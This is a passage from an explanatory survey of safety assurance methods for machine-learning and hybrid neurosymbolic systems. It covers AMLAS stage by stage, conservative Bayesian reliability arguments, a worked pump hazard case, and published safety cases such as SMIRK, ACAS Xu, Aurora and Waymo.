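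Aviation researchers are testing an approach that focuses on the product. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) uses three "Overarching Properties". Intent means that the specified behaviour is what users need, and correctness means that the system does what the specification requires. Innocuity means that anything in the system beyond the specification does no unacceptable harm. Innocuity is likely to be the hardest to show for a hybrid whose training adds units, because the requirements don't cover those units.

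*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) combines the two approaches. Evidence from the development process gives assessors some initial confidence, which failure-free operation then increases. The framework uses conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the worst case consistent with the assessors' beliefs.

For example, assessors may want to show that a network fails on no more than a share *p* of the demands placed on it. The development process gives them a confidence *θ* that it fails on no more than a smaller share *ε*. In the worst case, the true failure rate is either exactly *ε* or just above *p*. After *n* demands without a failure, their confidence that the rate is no higher than *p* is therefore at least

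*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / (*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*)

With *p* = 1 in 10,000 and *ε* = 1 in 100,000, the results are:

| Initial confidence *θ* | After 10,000 demands | After 30,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 94% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% |

A good process can therefore replace a lot of testing, but only if the initial confidence is justified. Assessors who start at 90% confidence when the evidence supports only 50% would claim 96% after 10,000 demands instead of 71%. The dispute over process arguments is then about how much confidence a good process should give assessors, which is hard to measure for a new kind of system.

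The calculation also assumes that demands are independent and that neither the network nor its environment changes, so it does not apply directly to a network that keeps learning in service, as SLANN allows.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

The University of York's later method for machine learning uses both kinds of argument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides an argument template for each of six stages, and developers fill in the templates with their own evidence. The method covers only the learned component and focuses on supervised learning before deployment. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists neurosymbolic reasoning among the techniques that the method still needs to be extended to cover.

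Their main example is a network that detects stop signs. An earlier section describes adding a program that checks whether each detected sign has eight sides. This simple hybrid shows what AMLAS leaves out.

**Scoping.** Engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements apply to the network. In the example, it must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres, and report a nonexistent sign in less than 1% of frames. AMLAS assumes that the requirements for the whole system are correct. In the hybrid, developers would also have to divide the requirement between the network and the program. If the shape check rejects 2% of the signs the network finds, the network must find about 97% for the two together to reach 95%.

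Developers translate the safety requirements into performance measures for the model. The example requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare. This measure combines missed signs, false reports and errors in position, so developers have to show that meeting the threshold protects against each of them. A hybrid system would need a similar argument that each formal rule means the same as the traffic law or expert judgement behind it.

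**Data management.** AMLAS requires the data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example, the images come from Germany, so the team removes signs that do not exist on British roads. It also adds synthetic images of heavy rain because the dataset has too few. AMLAS has no equivalent requirements for a set of rules. Developers of a hybrid would have to argue that the rules contain no dangerous gaps or contradictions and that the data let the network learn what each symbol means.

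During model learning, developers record their design choices and test candidate models. If they inserted rules into the network, they should also show that it followed those rules before training, and record which rules training changed and who approved the changes.

**Verification.** Developers test the model on images that were not used in its development, and can also use formal proofs. If the safety case relies on extracted rules, it needs evidence that they match the network's behavior for each dangerous output. The safety case also needs an argument that the program is safe whenever the network has the verified properties.

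**Deployment.** Developers test the model on its final hardware and plan how to monitor it. In the example, the converted model stores its weights at lower precision, so the team repeats the verification. AMLAS also applies to updates to the learned component. But if engineers edit only a rule, the network stays the same, and they need a separate argument that its symbols suit the new rule.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning. It keeps the six stages but replaces the fixed datasets with plans for training, testing and verification, and it applies the four data requirements to the simulator in which the model learns. A version for hybrids could likewise keep the data requirements and add requirements for rules and translations.

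### One hazard from claim to evidence

The pump provides a short example of a complete argument. The hazard is that an overheated pump keeps running and catches fire. The claim is that this happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases of overheating outside test mode. Five smaller claims support it (the numbers are hypothetical):

1. **The rule is right.** Tests on heated pumps show that stopping at 90 °C prevents a fire.
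2. **The network follows the rule.** A proof covers every temperature above 90 °C with test mode off, whatever the vibration.
3. **The controller runs the network that developers verified.** The proof covers the rounded weights, and the installed file matches the verified one.
4. **The inputs describe the real pump.** Calibration records show that the thermometer reads too low in 1 in 1,000 cases of overheating.
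5. **The command stops the pump.** The relay fails once in 50,000 commands.

The fourth claim is the weakest. The thermometer and the relay together let the pump keep running in about one of every 980 cases, roughly ten times the permitted rate. Neither the proof nor the extra rule about critical temperatures helps, because both depend on the same thermometer.

The team could add a second thermometer and stop the pump if either one exceeds 90 °C. If the two fail independently, both will read too low in one case in a million. But some faults, such as a damaged cable, could affect both. If these shared faults account for 5% of each thermometer's failures, the pump keeps running in about 1 in 14,000 cases and the claim holds. If they account for 10%, the rate rises to about 1 in 8,300 and the claim fails. The weakest part of the safety case is now the estimate of shared faults, which may be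 based on little more than engineering judgement.

In a car with a camera, the fourth claim would be that the symbol "pedestrian" matches real pedestrians. Developers can support this claim only with statistics.

### How far published safety cases have gone

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents the most complete public example of a safety case that follows AMLAS. The system, SMIRK, uses machine learning to recognise pedestrians and brakes if a collision is imminent. The safety case includes all 34 documents and other items that AMLAS calls for, and anyone can inspect both the argument and the software. SMIRK has run only in simulation, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle.

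Researchers have written detailed arguments for a hybrid version of ACAS Xu, but these do not amount to certification. The designers of the version that combines neural networks with a safety net wrote an assurance case with 120 elements. They thought that matching the reference tables might not be enough, and planned to compare the hybrid with the original system in simulated encounters. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* develops argument templates for ACAS Xu from a draft of the joint aviation standard.

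Christensen and colleagues matched their safety nets to EASA's objectives for learning assurance. The safety nets meet the verification objectives because they correct every error at the grid points. In Proposed Issue 03, however, EASA also asks for a performance guarantee before testing, which the safety nets do not provide.

The simplified systems are also much smaller than ACAS Xu. Each simplified horizontal table has 53,792 points, while a table for the full range of ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion at similar spacing. The researchers have not yet applied their argument to a system that an aircraft could use.

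Paul and colleagues studied a hypothetical runway system. After touchdown, neural networks use images from three cameras to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. A conventional flight management system then steers the aircraft. The researchers assigned the runway system Design Assurance Level A, the strictest in aviation, to test their arguments on a more demanding case than their earlier Level D example. The US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored the work but has not adopted it as policy.

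AMLAS has been used in medicine, though on a system whose developers do not present it as a hybrid. Paterson and colleagues describe a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer that is in clinical trials and clinical use. After deployment, the team found that the tool could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team had missed this hazard during design and had to return to its hazard analysis.

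The most advanced deployments of hybrid systems are on public roads. *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* (Urmson, 2024) describes how Aurora's trucks learn from expert drivers but also have fixed rules, such as stopping at red lights. According to Aurora's *Guiding the Industry*, the company has completed safety cases for several releases and operates trucks on public roads without a human driver. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) covers testing, fault response and safety monitoring in operation.

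This is much stronger evidence of practical use than a simulation. But Aurora itself decides when its safety case is complete, and Urmson gives no figures for how often the trucks fail to recognise a red light.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, also describes a hybrid model in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025). The model's components exchange both learned numerical representations and explicit descriptions of objects and roads. The explicit descriptions let Waymo check for safety problems while the car is driving. For a safety case, Waymo would also need evidence of how often those descriptions are wrong and whether the checks catch the dangerous errors.
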